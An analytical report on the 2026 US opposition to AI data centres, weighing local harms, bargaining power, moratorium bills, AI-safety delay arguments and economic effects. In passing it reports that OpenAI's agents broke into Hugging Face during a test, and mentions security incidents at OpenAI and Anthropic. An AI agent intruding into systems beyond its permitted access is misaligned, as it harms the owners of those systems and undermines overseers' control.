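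### Air pollution and noise

Pollution near data centres comes mostly from on-site power generation. The backup diesel generators at grid-connected sites seldom run, and JLARC found that they contributed little to air pollution in Northern Virginia. Sites that burn gas all day, as the turbines in Memphis and Southaven do, pollute much more. Opponents therefore have a much stronger case against an off-grid data centre than against one with a grid connection, though the power stations that supply the grid may pollute the air elsewhere.

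Even sceptics accept that noise can be a problem. Metacast's *Andy Masley on the data center backlash* (2026), which introduces an interview with Masley, says that data centres "really do produce noise and air pollution". Cooling fans and turbines hum day and night, so the noise can disturb sleep without being loud enough to damage hearing. Distance, walls and quieter fans all help a lot. JLARC found that about a third of Virginia's data centres were near homes, so noise is a serious complaint at some sites and irrelevant at many others.

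Noise and exhaust are also easier to check than effects on bills. Officials can measure both at the nearest house and make a permit depend on the results.

### Jobs and tax breaks

In Gallup's survey, 55% of people who favoured a local data centre mentioned jobs. Construction employs a lot of people, but only for a year or two at each building. JLARC estimated that a typical data centre in Virginia needed about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 once it opened. Very large campuses employ more, and Amazon had already hired about 1,000 people at New Carlisle.

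The $1.9 billion in tax breaks for that site looks expensive for 1,000 jobs, at $1.9 million per job. However, the county would have collected none of that tax if Amazon had gone elsewhere, and it still expects over $20 million a year. The real cost of the tax breaks depends on whether Amazon would have come without them, which outsiders can't easily know.

A data centre can also benefit its county while costing its state money. In Virginia, counties collect property tax on the expensive computers inside, and JLARC found that data centres provided up to 31% of local revenue in some mature markets. The state gives up sales tax on the same equipment, and JLARC estimated that the state got back about 48 cents for each dollar it gave up. Opponents are right that data centres create few permanent jobs for the money they cost, but wrong if they claim that host communities get nothing.

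Pew found that the share of the public who thought data centres were mostly bad for local jobs rose from 15% in January 2026 to 24% in August. The share who thought they were mostly bad for local tax revenue rose from 12% to 21%. About as many people still thought they were mostly good for these things.

### Foreign influence and paid organisers

O'Leary blames foreigners for the opposition, and a headline inserted in Pfeiffer's article says that foreign influence operations are fuelling the movement. The article itself gives no evidence for this. Masley, who thinks many of the movement's claims are wrong, examined the evidence of Chinese involvement and concluded that the opposition is almost entirely homegrown.

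Foreign accounts may well have posted about data centres, since they post about many divisive American issues. Anyone who claims the posts mattered would need to show that they reached many Americans and changed their minds. Ordinary news coverage is a simpler explanation for the opposition. Masley lists critical stories since 2023 from NPR, the Associated Press, The Washington Post and other mainstream outlets, which reach far more people than an obscure network of fake accounts is likely to.

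Some organisers are paid, such as the Sierra Club's staff, but they are very unlikely to have caused the 33-point shift in Heatmap's national poll. A complaint about noise can also be true even if the organiser behind it is paid.

### Secrecy and lobbying by the companies

The companies' use of shell companies and non-disclosure agreements has done more to encourage suspicion than any foreign government seems to have done. Secrecy also makes false claims harder to correct. Apart from DeKalb's metering, Sultana and Ahmed found no public records that could verify the energy, water or carbon figures for their three sites. A resident who hears a frightening number from a neighbour and a reassuring one from the developer often has no independent way to tell which is right.

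Companies have responded with money and persuasion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Meta had announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments near its data centres, and that OpenAI was trying to win over state and local officials. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said companies had to "show up, listen, and directly respond with specifics". Metering water use and publishing the results would provide those specifics. The fund might make up for some of the harm, but it doesn't let residents check how much harm there is.

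Better information might not win many people over. In a Caltech experiment, researchers described a data centre's electricity use in several ways, such as comparing it with that of 100,000 homes or an aluminium smelter, and more than 60% of people opposed the data centre whichever description they were given. Masley once cited a survey in which learning that a data centre would recycle its water seemed to raise support by 31 points, but he withdrew the claim after a reader showed that the survey's presentation of the result was misleading.

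### Proportion and staying power

The movement has some features of a moral panic. False claims have spread widely, and people seem more alarmed by data centres in general than by the ones they know. Pew calculates that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data centre, but only 23% think there might be one near their home, according to Fortune (2026), so many evidently haven't noticed the one near them. Pew also found that people who live near data centres have much the same opinion of them as people who don't. If data centres usually ruined their surroundings, people nearby should like them less.

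That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the new sites are so different from the existing ones. Pew found that 87% of existing data centres are in urban areas, while two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. People who have never noticed a server building in a nearby office park have learned little from it about living beside a gigawatt campus with its own gas turbines.

The way people compare data centres with other buildings is harder to defend. In Gallup's March survey, 71% opposed a local data centre and 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, although data centres don't require plans to evacuate a whole town after an accident. The University of Virginia asked people who didn't support a local data centre how large a tax rebate would change their minds, and the median answer was $10,000. Amazon's $143 million payment to St. Joseph County comes to roughly $500 per resident. Survey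 answers about money are unreliable, since people don't have to stick to them and are tempted to ask for more, but the gap between $10,000 and $500 is very large.

Whether opponents' response is proportionate depends on what they ask for. Requiring a water meter or a noise limit costs a developer little and protects people if the developer's forecasts are wrong. A short pause can be reasonable where officials have no rules for a project far bigger than any they have dealt with. A permanent ban on every large data centre is much harder to justify by local harm alone, because some sites would use little water, pay for their own power and be miles from the nearest house.

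The sudden rise in opposition also looks like a panic, but it is too early to say whether it will fade like one. Heatmap found 75% opposed in August, and other polls found 63% in October and 57% in November, but differences in pollsters and questions alone can move the result by 20 points. Virginia's campaigners have kept going since 2023, and developers keep proposing new sites, which gives people new reasons to object. Heatmap has used the same wording each time, so its next poll should give a better idea of whether opposition has peaked.

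## The case that opposition reduces risk

People who think the opposition reduces risk make three main arguments: it protects people near the sites from local harm, it gives the public bargaining power over AI companies, and it slows AI down while researchers and governments catch up. Even when residents are right about the water and the noise, their opposition may not make anyone safer if the developer builds the same thing beside another town. Delay mainly addresses catastrophic AI risk, while bargaining power could help reduce both that and local harm. Supporters say much less about national resilience, although refusing a site on an overloaded grid might help there too.

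### Protecting people near the sites

*The Need for Transformative, North Star Policy*, AI Now Institute's introduction to a guide for campaigners and officials, argues for protecting residents from hyperscale data centres, which use up scarce resources, pollute, raise bills and bring fewer economic benefits than developers promise. Local and state officials control much of what a developer needs, so they can spare residents some of that harm by refusing a site or allowing it only on strict terms. Residents would have cleaner air and quieter nights whatever the computers were used for, even if AI progress continued at the same speed.

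In AI Now Institute's *Resisting AI Data Centers with Alli Finn and Matt Rodriguez*, Finn, who co-wrote the guide, argues that if data centres were good for the places that host them, billionaires would build them where they live. This is a weak argument, because billionaires don't live beside sewage works either, and every town needs one.

Officials can restrict a project without banning it. Slides that AI Now Institute (2026) prepared for local campaigners list pauses, conditional permits, noise rules, water protections and limits on energy use, as well as refusal. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wants enforceable protections and cheap renewable power to keep the build-out from raising bills and damaging health. Brookings accepts that a moratorium can give a community time to negotiate a benefits agreement, a contract in which the developer promises money or other help in return for local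 support.

The argument depends most on the harm not moving elsewhere. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes a developer that withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one in Stokes County, a hundred miles to the north. A reader objected that it was hardly the same project, because the Stokes site covered 1,800 acres and the Matthews site 120. If the reader is right, the developer might have wanted the Stokes site anyway. The worry is still serious. Tsui and Martin (2026) warn in *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* that a local victory can simply transfer harm to people less able to protest.

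AI Now Institute shares this worry and wants Congress to stop developers from moving to places with weaker rules. It proposes a temporary national moratorium, during which states and towns would write their own protections. It also wants any federal law to let them set stricter rules than the national ones. A developer would then have less to gain by moving. But this is an argument for a national law, which a county that has to vote next week can't wait for.

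The objection that opposition moves harm elsewhere is weaker when opponents seek conditions, because a developer who accepts them and stays doesn't move any harm. DC Blox stayed in Henrico County with a smaller building, and Project Cardinal in Illinois now faces penalties if it uses too much water. The case for outright refusal is strongest where a site has unusually many neighbours or unusually little water, because almost any replacement site would do less damage.

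### Bargaining power over AI companies

Astra Taylor, a writer and co-founder of the Debt Collective, which organises people in debt, thinks data centres matter for a bigger reason, which is that disrupting them gives people a way to influence AI companies. She and Saul Levin made this argument in a Guardian article, which she explained in Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*. She argues that most Americans want stricter rules for AI, but the companies have money and direct access to President Trump. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont estimates that the AI industry had put $400 million into the 2026 elections by the time she spoke. Taylor argues that people who can't match that spending have to disrupt something the companies need.

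Data centres are a good target because they need a particular piece of land and permission from officials whom residents can meet and vote out. Taylor calls data centres "local chokepoints". If enough towns refuse them, companies and governments will have to bargain, and she hopes Democrats will then propose AI regulation, a jobs guarantee and a requirement to use green energy.

Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* goes further and calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to win democratic control of AI. That is an exaggeration, since Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI, according to Understanding AI. But most people don't belong to a union that can shut down an industry, and many of them can vote in a county where someone wants to build a data centre.

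This argument can hold even if AI progress doesn't slow at all, because companies might make concessions to avoid years of hearings, lawsuits and hostile elections. But it holds only if the fights burden them enough to make concessions worthwhile.

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) support the opposition but call it "just a starting point". They think AI companies can overcome protests against the projects that matter most to them and accept losing many of the rest. Opponents mostly defeat speculative, early-stage proposals, some of which would have failed anyway. The data centre in Saline, Michigan, went ahead despite the local vote against it because its developers sued the township of about 3,000 people and forced a settlement.

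Schneier and Sanders also suspect that companies would rather argue about buildings than about how their products affect teaching, medicine or law. They want campaigners to press for publicly controlled AI systems, taxes on AI computing and limits on corporate money in politics.

Taylor answers that the fights have already changed the political conversation and given people somewhere to meet and organise. Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that only federal legislation can restrain an industry this big. Together, these replies make a more plausible version of the argument, in which local fights matter mainly because they build the support needed for a national halt to construction. A company can absorb the loss of a site in Indiana, but not a halt across the whole country. President Trump opposes a moratorium, so winning one will take a long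 time.

Even then, the people who can block a project may not want to trade that power for rules on AI. A county board can grant a permit in exchange for a water meter or a new fire station. It can also restrict how its own agencies use AI, as AI Now Institute's *AI Regulation* recommends, but it has little power over how OpenAI trains its models. In Tucson, Arizona, anger over Amazon's Project Blue helped campaigners win support for a draft ordinance on large water users. The ordinance might protect the city's water from later projects, but it isn't a rule about AI, and the developer carried on with Project Blue even after the city council rejected it.

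To win rules for AI, residents would have to keep pressing legislators after settling the fight over their own site. Many probably won't, since most opponents in Gallup's survey didn't mention AI itself. *Understanding AI* notes that factories making servers and electrical gear for data centres face almost no opposition. That could be because factories bring more jobs, but the lack of opposition suggests that most opponents are not trying to cut off the industry's supplies.

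One exception is Ypsilanti Township in Michigan, which opposed a data centre that would support nuclear research at Los Alamos. Tsui and Martin see moral objections there as well as economic ones. They also ask what would happen to the movement if companies put data centres in orbit, where nobody could hear them or share a grid with them. They doubt this is practical, but companies could get a similar effect on the ground with quieter fans and their own clean power. As opponents succeed in reducing local harm, most residents have less reason to keep fighting.

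Holly Buck, a professor at the University at Buffalo, calls moratoriums a strategic blunder that would probably concentrate wealth even more in *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (Jacobin, 2026). She would rather regulate AI as a public utility. Taylor likes the idea of democratic governance but thinks nobody will get it without leverage first. That reply is fair, because Buck's plan also needs a legislature willing to defy the industry, but it doesn't show that blocking data centres is the best way to get one.

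### Delaying more powerful AI

The idea of using land-use law to slow AI is older than most of the current fights. In *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool?*, posted in June 2024 on a forum popular with people worried about AI catastrophe, the pseudonymous writer freedomandutility (2024) asked whether anyone had studied the idea. NIMBY stands for "not in my backyard". One reader called the idea silly because AI companies could pay more or build elsewhere.

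Companies have often responded to local opposition by building elsewhere, but money hasn't always been enough to overcome it. A town can refuse a rezoning however much a company offers, and the industry lost nearly every local vote in November 2026 despite its spending.

In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on data centres, probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to Davidson's *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (2025). His concerns then included jobs and children's development. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would stop construction until Congress passes laws on AI. The aim is to slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

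Most state proposals address data centres' effects on nearby communities and the environment. Sanders's bill also covers AI safety as a whole, as Mother Jones (2026) pointed out. The opening findings of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. They also quote the 2023 open letter's question about whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. At a press conference, Sanders called AI "literally an existential threat", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

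Sanders's fears seem sincere. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* is sceptical of the bill but takes them seriously, and notes that in 1982, as mayor of Burlington, he wrote to President Reagan to warn that nuclear weapons could destroy all life on Earth.

The argument for delay goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody yet knows how to keep much more capable AI under control.
2. Companies need more and more compute to build it.
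3. If they can't build new data centres, they will have less compute than they would otherwise.
4. Dangerous systems will therefore arrive later.
5. Researchers and legislators will use the extra time to make those systems safer.

Unlike the other two arguments, this one fails completely if AI progress doesn't slow. Most of the dispute is therefore about how much companies depend on new data centres. They could keep using their existing ones and find better algorithms, which would let them train an equally capable model with less compute. A shortage of compute might push them to look harder for such algorithms.

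Supporters reply that researchers discover better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so a shortage of compute would slow that work too. This is reasonable, but it only shows that better algorithms wouldn't make up for all the missing compute. The bill would also stop companies from upgrading existing data centres, which would make it harder to get around the ban by fitting newer chips.

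Other countries are a bigger problem. Some supporters who fear an AI catastrophe argue that if every country adopted the same ban, the race to build dangerous AI would end. That is a good reason to want a treaty, but it doesn't show much about what would happen if only the United States stopped. Some of their allies think even a worldwide ban would only slow the race, because algorithms might improve until one small machine could do the work of today's data centres, though many of these allies would still welcome the extra years.

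Sanders's bill would partly address this problem by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have said they would favour slowing down if others did too, and the bill quotes them. A law would at least make all American companies stop building at once, which no single company's promise can do.

The export ban would not stop China from making its own chips or using those it already has. It would also apply to many American allies at first, because the laws they would need include measures to protect jobs and share the wealth AI creates. Some might pass such laws to get chips, while others would look for another supplier.

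Congress would have to use the extra time to pass new laws, because the bill ties the end of the moratorium to them. It could not simply wait and then restart construction. One of those laws would require federal approval of AI products before their release. That would not be enough to prevent loss of control, because some of the danger comes earlier, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

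In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that fits the delay argument better. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, it would permanently ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban. Unlike a ban on new data centres, the bill would apply to models trained in existing ones.

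### A ban as a signal

A moratorium that barely slowed AI could still change what people consider possible. If Congress stopped construction because AI is dangerous, other governments might take the danger more seriously and some young researchers might choose another field. Legislators who had voted for one restriction might find it easier to vote for the next. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe value Sanders's moratorium largely for these effects.

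Support for a data centre moratorium became respectable quickly. The environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national one in October 2025, and its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people mostly dismissed it out of hand. Other groups signed on within months. When Denver's mayor announced a moratorium in February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that people no longer saw his proposal as a fringe idea. By November, dozens of winning candidates for Congress supported a federal moratorium.

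But the signal is only useful if people understand it as a warning about AI. When a town bans data centres to save its aquifer, other governments see a concern about water rather than AI. Sanders's bill deals with this by explicitly stating the fear of losing control of AI. Some campaigners would go further and add clauses about untested AI models to county bans and ballot measures. Courts might well strike those clauses down, but voters would already have had to think about the models.

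So far, politicians seem much more comfortable with stopping construction than with stopping AI. In August 2026, Axios asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's proposal to pause AI itself (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). None embraced it, and almost none criticised it. They may have avoided taking a side because they thought the idea was popular but risky to support.

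Being open about the fear of extinction can also drive away the movement's allies. One reader of Asterisk hoped the moratorium bill would bring AI safety campaigners and data centre opponents together. But Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes about AI and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left", some of whom think warnings about all-powerful AI are just another way for the companies to advertise it.

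## The case that opposition does little for AI safety or sets it back

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe doubt that blocking data centres will help to prevent one. Readers often ask Andy Masley, who challenges exaggerated claims about data centres, why he doesn't let those claims pass, since they might slow down a technology he considers dangerous. In a 2026 essay, Masley answers that the backlash looks neutral to somewhat negative for AI safety, though he is very unsure. These doubts are only about catastrophic risk, so a town could still be right to refuse a noisy data centre even if refusing it did nothing to make AI safer.

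### Training and inference

Local opponents may be stopping data centres that don't train frontier models. Masley thinks frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, often far from anyone who might object, and he knows of no case where opponents blocked one. He thinks restrictions elsewhere mainly affect inference. If so, they make AI slower and more expensive for the public while companies keep training more dangerous models. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by only about 5 to 10 hours.

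The record so far mostly supports him. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) shows residents of Saline, Michigan, rallying against a site for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, but construction went ahead. Brookings also expects moratoriums to do little to slow projects already under way.

Texas may be a harder test. Its incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, intends to halt new projects until the state adopts safeguards, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. OpenAI's Abilene campus is in Texas, but the halt might not affect it. None of the five sites with the largest planned capacity is in the state.

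Masley also argues that AI companies can't be very worried about the backlash, because they spend little of their revenue fighting it. That argument became less convincing after the November elections. Meta's president then said that building data centres would become harder, and UA.News reports that fear of new restrictions contributed to a large sell-off of AI-related shares. But investors may mostly fear losing income from inference, which would fit Masley's view.

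His argument depends on a sharper distinction between training and inference than exists. A company that lacks enough chips to serve its customers might divert some from training, because customers bring in money. Blocking inference sites could then slow training indirectly. But a company racing its competitors might keep those chips on training and raise its prices instead, and outsiders can't easily tell which it would do.

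Inference can also be dangerous in itself. A model often does better on a hard problem with more computing time, and an attacker with enough chips can run many copies at once. Restrictions on inference might therefore reduce misuse a little even if they didn't affect training.

These arguments do not apply to a national halt, which would also cover training campuses. Sen. Bernie Sanders's moratorium bill applies to any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale". Nat Purser, a policy advocate writing in Asterisk, thinks the bill is too broad because a site above 20 megawatts would count if it could deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, as some ordinary cloud computing centres can.

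Purser also doubts that a national halt would hold back the rest of the world. Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions to sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. But Singapore is a weak guide to the effects of a US halt. It is a small city-state, and companies could install the same chips in neighbouring countries, whereas the United States has much more control over who gets the best chips.

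### Pressure towards better algorithms

A company that can't build new data centres may try harder to get more out of the machines it already has. Its researchers can look for better algorithms. They can also improve a finished model's results without retraining it, by giving it better instructions, software tools and ways to check its work.

Checking a model's work can substantially raise its success rate. Suppose a model completes a task half the time, and a reliable test shows whether it succeeded. If it retries once after a failure, and the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, its success rate rises to 75%, while the cost at most doubles. Programmers already have many such tests for code, but business plans and legal strategies are harder to check.

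A moratorium on new data centres would not restrict most of this research. A shortage of compute would still hinder it, because researchers have to run models many times to find out which changes help. The improvements may also get smaller as researchers exhaust the easiest ones.

It is harder to show that a shortage would make companies put more effort into finding better algorithms. They already have a huge incentive to find them, because a better algorithm lets them do more with every chip they own. The best evidence comes from China. Purser argues that long-lasting export controls have encouraged more efficient use of chips there, as well as efforts to replace foreign suppliers. This suggests that scarcity pushes companies towards efficiency, but not that Chinese companies gained as much as they would have from more chips.

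If the pressure is real, it could make AI harder to control. A government can count buildings and chips, but an algorithm is information, which a departing employee can take to a rival. Smaller developers might then be able to train models that only the biggest companies can afford today.

This objection applies more strongly to a national or international halt. A company that loses one site can build in the next county, but under a worldwide ban, better algorithms would be one of its few ways to keep improving its AI. If the ban then ended suddenly, companies could combine those algorithms with a rapid increase in new chips, a danger researchers call compute overhang. A law that restricted training itself would address more of the problem, though researchers could still test new ideas on small models.

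### Keeping track of large sites

Frontier training currently needs a small number of enormous campuses that give off a lot of heat. Masley considers this lucky, because it makes the training easier to locate. Spreading the computing over smaller buildings would make that harder. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, also thinks it helps that governments have to watch only a few large companies with a lot of equipment.

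Opponents don't seem to have made companies spread out over smaller sites so far. The record size for a single site keeps doubling, and Tract replaced its blocked Arizona project with a similar one nearby. The 25-megawatt caps that some Midwestern voters approved could have more effect. But a company would need about 40 sites of that size to match New Carlisle, so it would probably look for a county without a cap first.

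Opposition has also made some sites easier to monitor. A flight over Colossus in Memphis by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) showed that xAI had far more turbines than its permit application covered. Hearings and lawsuits have revealed other details that developers wanted to keep private. Outsiders can use such details to estimate roughly how much computing a site does, but not to learn what models the company is training.

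A national moratorium could make monitoring easier. The bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders would let the Energy Department inspect AI data centres and subpoena information, and would require it to publish a quarterly report on each one. The reports would have to cover energy use, water use, noise and wages, but not the number of chips or the models trained on them. Congress would need to add those for the reports to be much use in preventing a catastrophe.

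An international halt would depend on monitoring even more, because each country would want proof that the others had stopped. Large campuses would help because inspectors could find them more easily than smaller sites.

### False claims and public trust

People who warn about extinction are already asking the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction. Masley thinks they can't risk repeating false statistics about water, because listeners may decide that the warnings about AI are just as careless. He also thinks bad arguments would draw people who don't check facts into a field that depends on careful judgement.

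Masley recalls a panellist asking whether effective altruists were "just hopping on the AI bandwagon". He and others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had worried about AI for years. The question shows how easily outsiders can confuse one group of critics with another, though it was a single remark and wasn't about data centres.

As far as Masley knows, no AI safety group is spreading the false claims, so the damage would have to come by association. For example, opponents of AI regulation could dismiss a later safety bill as environmentalism in disguise.

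Purser worries that a moratorium led by progressives could turn AI safety into a left-wing cause when it needs support from both parties. Sanders's emphasis may encourage this. Purser notes that Sanders's statement on the moratorium began with the environment and electricity costs and came to AI safety last. MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* reports that after the November elections Sanders accused technology companies of "wrecking the environment, gutting jobs and threatening humanity's future", again listing the environment first and humanity's future last.

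Supporters reply that the movement extends beyond the left. Jacobin points to conservative farmers who fought a data centre in Howell Township, Michigan. Leicht notes that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, also expressed sympathy with the sponsors' concerns soon after they introduced the bill.

Democrats and Republicans in Washington are nevertheless moving apart on data centres. American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* reports that Democrats campaigned against data centres and gained 44 House seats and nine Senate seats, while Republicans struggled to agree on a response. Purser's worry looks more justified than it did in spring, at least in Congress.

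Campaigners for a national or international halt can avoid this problem by making an honest case about AI without mentioning water, but they would still need a majority. Leicht points out that people worried about jobs or the environment have much bigger lobbies than people worried about extinction. The bigger groups would probably choose the slogans, and would have more say over which clauses were kept.

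### The idea that AI is useless

Calling AI a waste of water and electricity can suggest that it does nothing worthwhile. Masley has met many people who had never really tried a chatbot, almost always because they thought it was terrible for the environment. He thinks watching how quickly the models improve is the easiest way to start taking the dangers of advanced AI seriously, and that people who refuse to use them never see that improvement.

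Some critics think AI is dangerous because it is capable, while others think it is dangerous because it is not. Masley's main example of the second view is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential 2021 paper which argued that language models stitch together plausible text without understanding it. Someone who accepts this argument may want rules against misinformation but has little reason to fear that a model will escape human control.

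Masley relies mostly on personal experience here, and polls suggest that the problem is smaller than he fears. Annenberg found that heavy users of AI were nearly as likely as non-users to oppose a local data centre, so getting more people to try chatbots might not reduce opposition much. In Quinnipiac's poll, most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, which suggests that most of them don't think it is useless, although some may think that employers will use it even if it is.

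Some opponents do take AI's power seriously and fight data centres because they fear it. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* quotes a commentator who calls the movement a rational response to what AI companies' leaders have said in public. A writer quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) thinks people who are anxious about AI oppose data centres because they can use zoning rules to keep out a building but have no say over what AI companies do.

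A national halt could spread either idea. Anyone who read the findings in Sanders's bill would learn that prominent researchers think AI might wipe out humanity, but a voter who heard only about electricity bills would not. Either way, the halt could make the best models scarcer or more expensive, so fewer people would find out for themselves what they can do.

### What would change the sceptics' minds

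Masley says he could be badly wrong if the backlash leads to a national moratorium with export controls strict enough to limit China's ability to catch up. He thinks that might be good policy. Otherwise, he expects little benefit, and he worries that politicians could take credit for a moratorium and neglect rules for AI models.

Sanders's bill includes a moratorium and export controls. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, presents its ban on chip exports as a way to promote "global AI safety coordination". Purser objects that the labour and environmental conditions attached to the ban would use up American influence on goals unrelated to AI safety.

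Congress has moved closer to a moratorium since Sanders introduced the bill. In March, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported little change by July. By mid-November, leading House Democrats were calling for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

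Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes there, and overriding a veto from President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber. The Democrats' first proposals are also far too narrow to meet Masley's condition. At least a dozen members of Congress have backed bans on building data centres on public land, according to American Journal News.

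Leicht fears that Congress will pass a moratorium, which is popular, and put off effective controls abroad, which are difficult. He expects the coalition against AI to settle for this because its members want different things and politicians want a victory before the next election. Money and talent would then move to other countries, where American voters have no say. He doesn't think a treaty would come in time to prevent this, and a single country that refused to join could attract much of the industry.

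Leicht would rather keep the present arrangement, in which private companies compete and democracies control most of the supply chain. He wants to add transparency rules and independent audits first, then more specific laws once the audits show what is going wrong.

That preference depends on the present arrangement being reasonably safe. Leicht made the argument about a week after Sanders introduced the bill in March, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anyone who thinks companies are losing control of their models has less reason to protect the arrangement. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, but accepts that the downsides may sometimes outweigh the benefits.

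Other sceptics would reject a halt even if every country joined. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a halt could become a permanent tyranny. Stricter export controls or a treaty would not answer that objection.

Some sceptics who want a treaty against superintelligence can imagine a national moratorium helping. Delaying AI by a few months might leave the most important decisions to the president who takes office in January 2029. This would help only if those decisions would otherwise have come shortly before then and the new president handled them better.

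They would probably prefer Sanders's bill to make a pause in AI development respectable and then fail. Washington would start to take the danger seriously, and the bill's flaws would not become law. This would work only if the debate did not make AI safety a partisan issue.

Leicht doubted that the bill would win over moderates, because Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it within hours. But the idea of pausing AI itself has since gained some support. According to UA.News, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said after the November elections that her party's first steps should include a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. These proposals are much closer to what the sceptics want than a ban on building data centres, though the security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic may have done more than Sanders's bill to make them acceptable.

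## The case that opposition weakens the economy and national security

Other critics of the opposition don't want AI to slow down at all. They include free-market think tanks such as the Cato Institute, the Manhattan Institute and the R Street Institute, and the economist and blogger Noah Smith. Together, they argue that AI investment now drives much of US growth, that military and cyber defence depend on computing power, and that refusing capacity at home will send it abroad or leave China ahead. If they are right, a town that rejects a data centre may avoid some noise but make the country poorer and easier to attack.

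These critics differ over which refusals matter. Smith fears a sudden halt now, but argues in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* that limiting the resources devoted to AI would be good in the long run, because AI's owners could otherwise bid up the price of energy until ordinary people can't afford it. Jennifer Huddleston, quoted in Cato Institute's *Cato Expert* (2026), objects to states singling out data centres but thinks local communities are best placed to weigh up each project, so she would presumably accept some refusals.

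Parts of the argument also conflict with each other. Schrager, in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, writes that "if one state doesn't build data centers, another will". Depp (2026), in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, expects a refused project to take its investment and tax revenue elsewhere. If so, New York's pause mostly harms New York, and the country loses little. The national economy suffers only if most states refuse at once, moving is slow and expensive, or the project leaves the country. Smith accepts this, and became worried when Texas paused data centres too.

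### How much growth depends on AI

Axios cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that US investment in AI will reach about $600 billion in 2026, or 2% of GDP. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) uses a narrower definition and puts AI-related construction, hardware and networking at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter. Its total for all computing infrastructure, including what businesses would have bought anyway, is about 1.5%. Epoch AI's 1.4% figure for the same quarter is therefore best read as spending on computing in general, of which AI makes up a little over half.

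A large investment can add little to GDP, because GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $1 billion to investment and subtract $1 billion for imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, three Federal Reserve economists, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), estimated AI's contribution to growth by adding up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracting imports. They acknowledge that their method relies on strong assumptions, because official statistics have no category for AI. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), they found that AI added 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of the total. In the previous quarter it added only 0.14 points, because imports cancelled out most of the spending.

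*AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from the asset manager Apollo, gives a much higher share, measured over three quarters. That figure is hard to reconcile with the Fed economists' unless it includes much of the imported hardware. Shares of growth can also mislead when total growth is low. In late 2025 the economy grew at an annual rate of just 0.2%, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), so AI's 0.14 points would have been most of that quarter's growth despite being tiny.

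So far, opposition has not visibly hurt growth. Heatmap found that local opposition ended about $130 billion of planned projects between July and September 2026. In those months the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, its fastest in three years, and business spending on equipment rose at a rate of 21.8%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). The cancellations could still hurt growth in later years, when developers would have spent most of that money.

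### What a sudden stop would do

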